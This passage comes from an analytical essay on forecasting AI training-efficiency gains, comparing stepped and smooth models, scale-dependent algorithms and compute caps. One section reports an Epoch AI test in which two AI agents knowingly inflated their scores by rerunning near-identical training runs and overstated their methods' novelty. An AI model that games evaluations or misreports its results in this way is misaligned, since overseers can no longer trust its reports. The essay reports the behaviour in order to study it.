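The stepped forecast uses a rate of jumps per year, but jumps come from research, and the amount of research per year can change. If research effort rises tenfold and jumps become ten times as frequent, the chance of no jump in five years falls from 61% to less than 1%. If the same increase in effort only doubles the frequency of jumps, the chance falls to 37%.

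Davidson and Houlden's median values suggest the smaller effect. With a p of 0.3, ten times as much parallel labour multiplies the pace of progress by 10^0.3, or about 2. The factor is this small partly because the labour shares a fixed amount of computation. If computation for experiments also grew tenfold, the factor would be 10^0.6, or about 4, and the chance of no jump would be 14%. Davidson and Houlden estimated these values for smooth progress, so applying them to rare jumps is a guess.

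We can also estimate the chance of a new record by treating every attempt as an equally good random draw. As the total number of attempts grows from n to m, the chance of no new record is n/m. After 20 years of steady effort, the chance of no record in the next five years is 20/25, or 80%. If effort is ten times higher in those five years, they contain as many attempts as 50 earlier years, and the chance of no record falls to 20/70, or 29%.

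A plateau's length in years can therefore be misleading. If effort doubles every year, the last two years of a ten-year plateau contain three quarters of all the attempts.

### Can AI systems invent a training method?

Much of any future rise in effort would come from AI systems, and their attempts may not be as good as those of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. Two AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for training models after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had not seen this method and had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

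Neither agent's method came close to the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Both also made their methods sound newer than they were.

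Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are obstacles, though they note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

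The test covers only one invention, and a company could run many more agents than Epoch AI did. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. But someone would have to find that success among hundreds of reports with exaggerated results, and checking each one would take expensive training runs. This may be why AI systems have ended decades-old plateaus in textbook algorithms but struggled here, since checking a proof takes far fewer resources than checking a training method.

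Agents do better when they can measure success quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the previous record in a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. After two case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also distinguishes narrow tasks with a checkable result from research in general.

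The speedruns also show that some contributions are more fundamental than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, an optimizer that came from original human research and cut NanoGPT training time by 21% in one step. In Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun for AI agents, the winning changes were also to the optimizer, such as limits on the size of each update.

If AI labour doubled the pace of only the small improvements, the stepped forecast would give a gain of 58 times over five years without any jump, close to the smooth forecast of 76. Efficiency could then grow quickly for years even if AI systems never invented anything as important as the Transformer, as long as the small improvements didn't run out.

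### Forecasts at fixed compute

Davidson and Houlden hold computation constant, but the largest past gains in training efficiency grew with computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate the difference. With the actual growth in computation, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it rose by a factor of 155 over the same period, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the change to Transformers.

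The true difference may be larger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but in two studies the models' advantage keeps growing with computation. One study estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward the successes, but nobody has measured how its gain changes with computation.

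With fixed computation, researchers could also overlook a good method. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only later. Josephson's team tested several methods on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, while multi-query attention gave none in training. From these tests and the literature, Josephson estimates that methods that need a lot of computation account for perhaps 99% of past gains.

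Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are now close in size to the largest training runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal such methods.

The two largest scale-dependent changes support opposite sides. According to the notes, the Transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, so two small tests would have shown both the advantage and its growth with scale. The 2022 rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text supports Josephson, because a test at 10²⁰ operations would have shown almost no gain from it.

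Forethought's notes give arguments for both lower and higher forecasts of progress at fixed computation. Past progress at fixed computation was slower than people thought, so future progress may be too. But if each new scale of computation makes a new pool of ideas useful, the pool available at 10³² operations could be much richer than today's, and past progress is weak evidence about it. AI researchers who started work at that scale, with computation then held fixed, might find many large gains that nobody could look for before.

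The forecast also depends on the type of improvement. Much past work on model design made larger training runs possible without saving computation at a given size, and such work would be worth less if training runs stopped growing. Work on data might lose less value. Patel and Han report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt remarked that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by trial, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

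These differences affect policy. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit would gain a factor of 243 over five years. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, the gain would be about 25. The second figure is rough because the slower rate was measured at a much smaller scale, but a limit on computation would remain effective for longer if most gains depend on scale. In that case, plans that restrict research on algorithms while letting computation grow would be less effective. According to the notes, such restrictions would probably fail, because at large enough scale even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

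### Observations that would favour each forecast

The best evidence would come from comparing the training efficiency of each year's best method with that of the previous year's, using a fixed amount of computation.

| Observation | Favours the smooth forecast | Favours the stepped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain at fixed computation | Similar each year, or slowly shrinking | Small for years, then tenfold or more |
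| Largest single method's share of the gain | Small | Most of the total |
| Research effort per doubling | Rises steadily near the ceiling | Varies widely, with no trend before the last jump |
| A large increase in AI labour | The overall pace soon rises | Small improvements speed up, while large ones stay irregular |
| Progress at different companies | Speeds up gradually everywhere | Speeds up once at each company, when it adopts the same method |

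Some evidence already bears on the last row. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread with comments from later years, compares companies on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with a roughly straight line before and after each change. Many people credit Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with research, which would fit the smooth feedback loop. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up both companies, and that Anthropic began using it later. The data are sparse, and the index measures capability instead of efficiency. A further speedup at both companies without a new method would count against nostalgebraist's explanation.

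Good measurements could distinguish between the two illustrative forecasts fairly soon. After four years without a jump, efficiency would be 5 times higher under the stepped forecast and 32 times higher under the smooth one. Current estimates are too uncertain to do this, but companies could help by publishing each model's pretraining loss and how much computation it used.

Even if measured accurately, a gain of 5 times in four years would also fit smooth growth at 1.5 times a year with no jumps to come, and only a jump could rule that out. Until the evidence improves, a forecaster can combine the two illustrative forecasts. Weighting them equally gives a 30% chance of a 7.6-fold gain over five years, a 50% chance of about 76-fold and a 20% chance of 760-fold or more.
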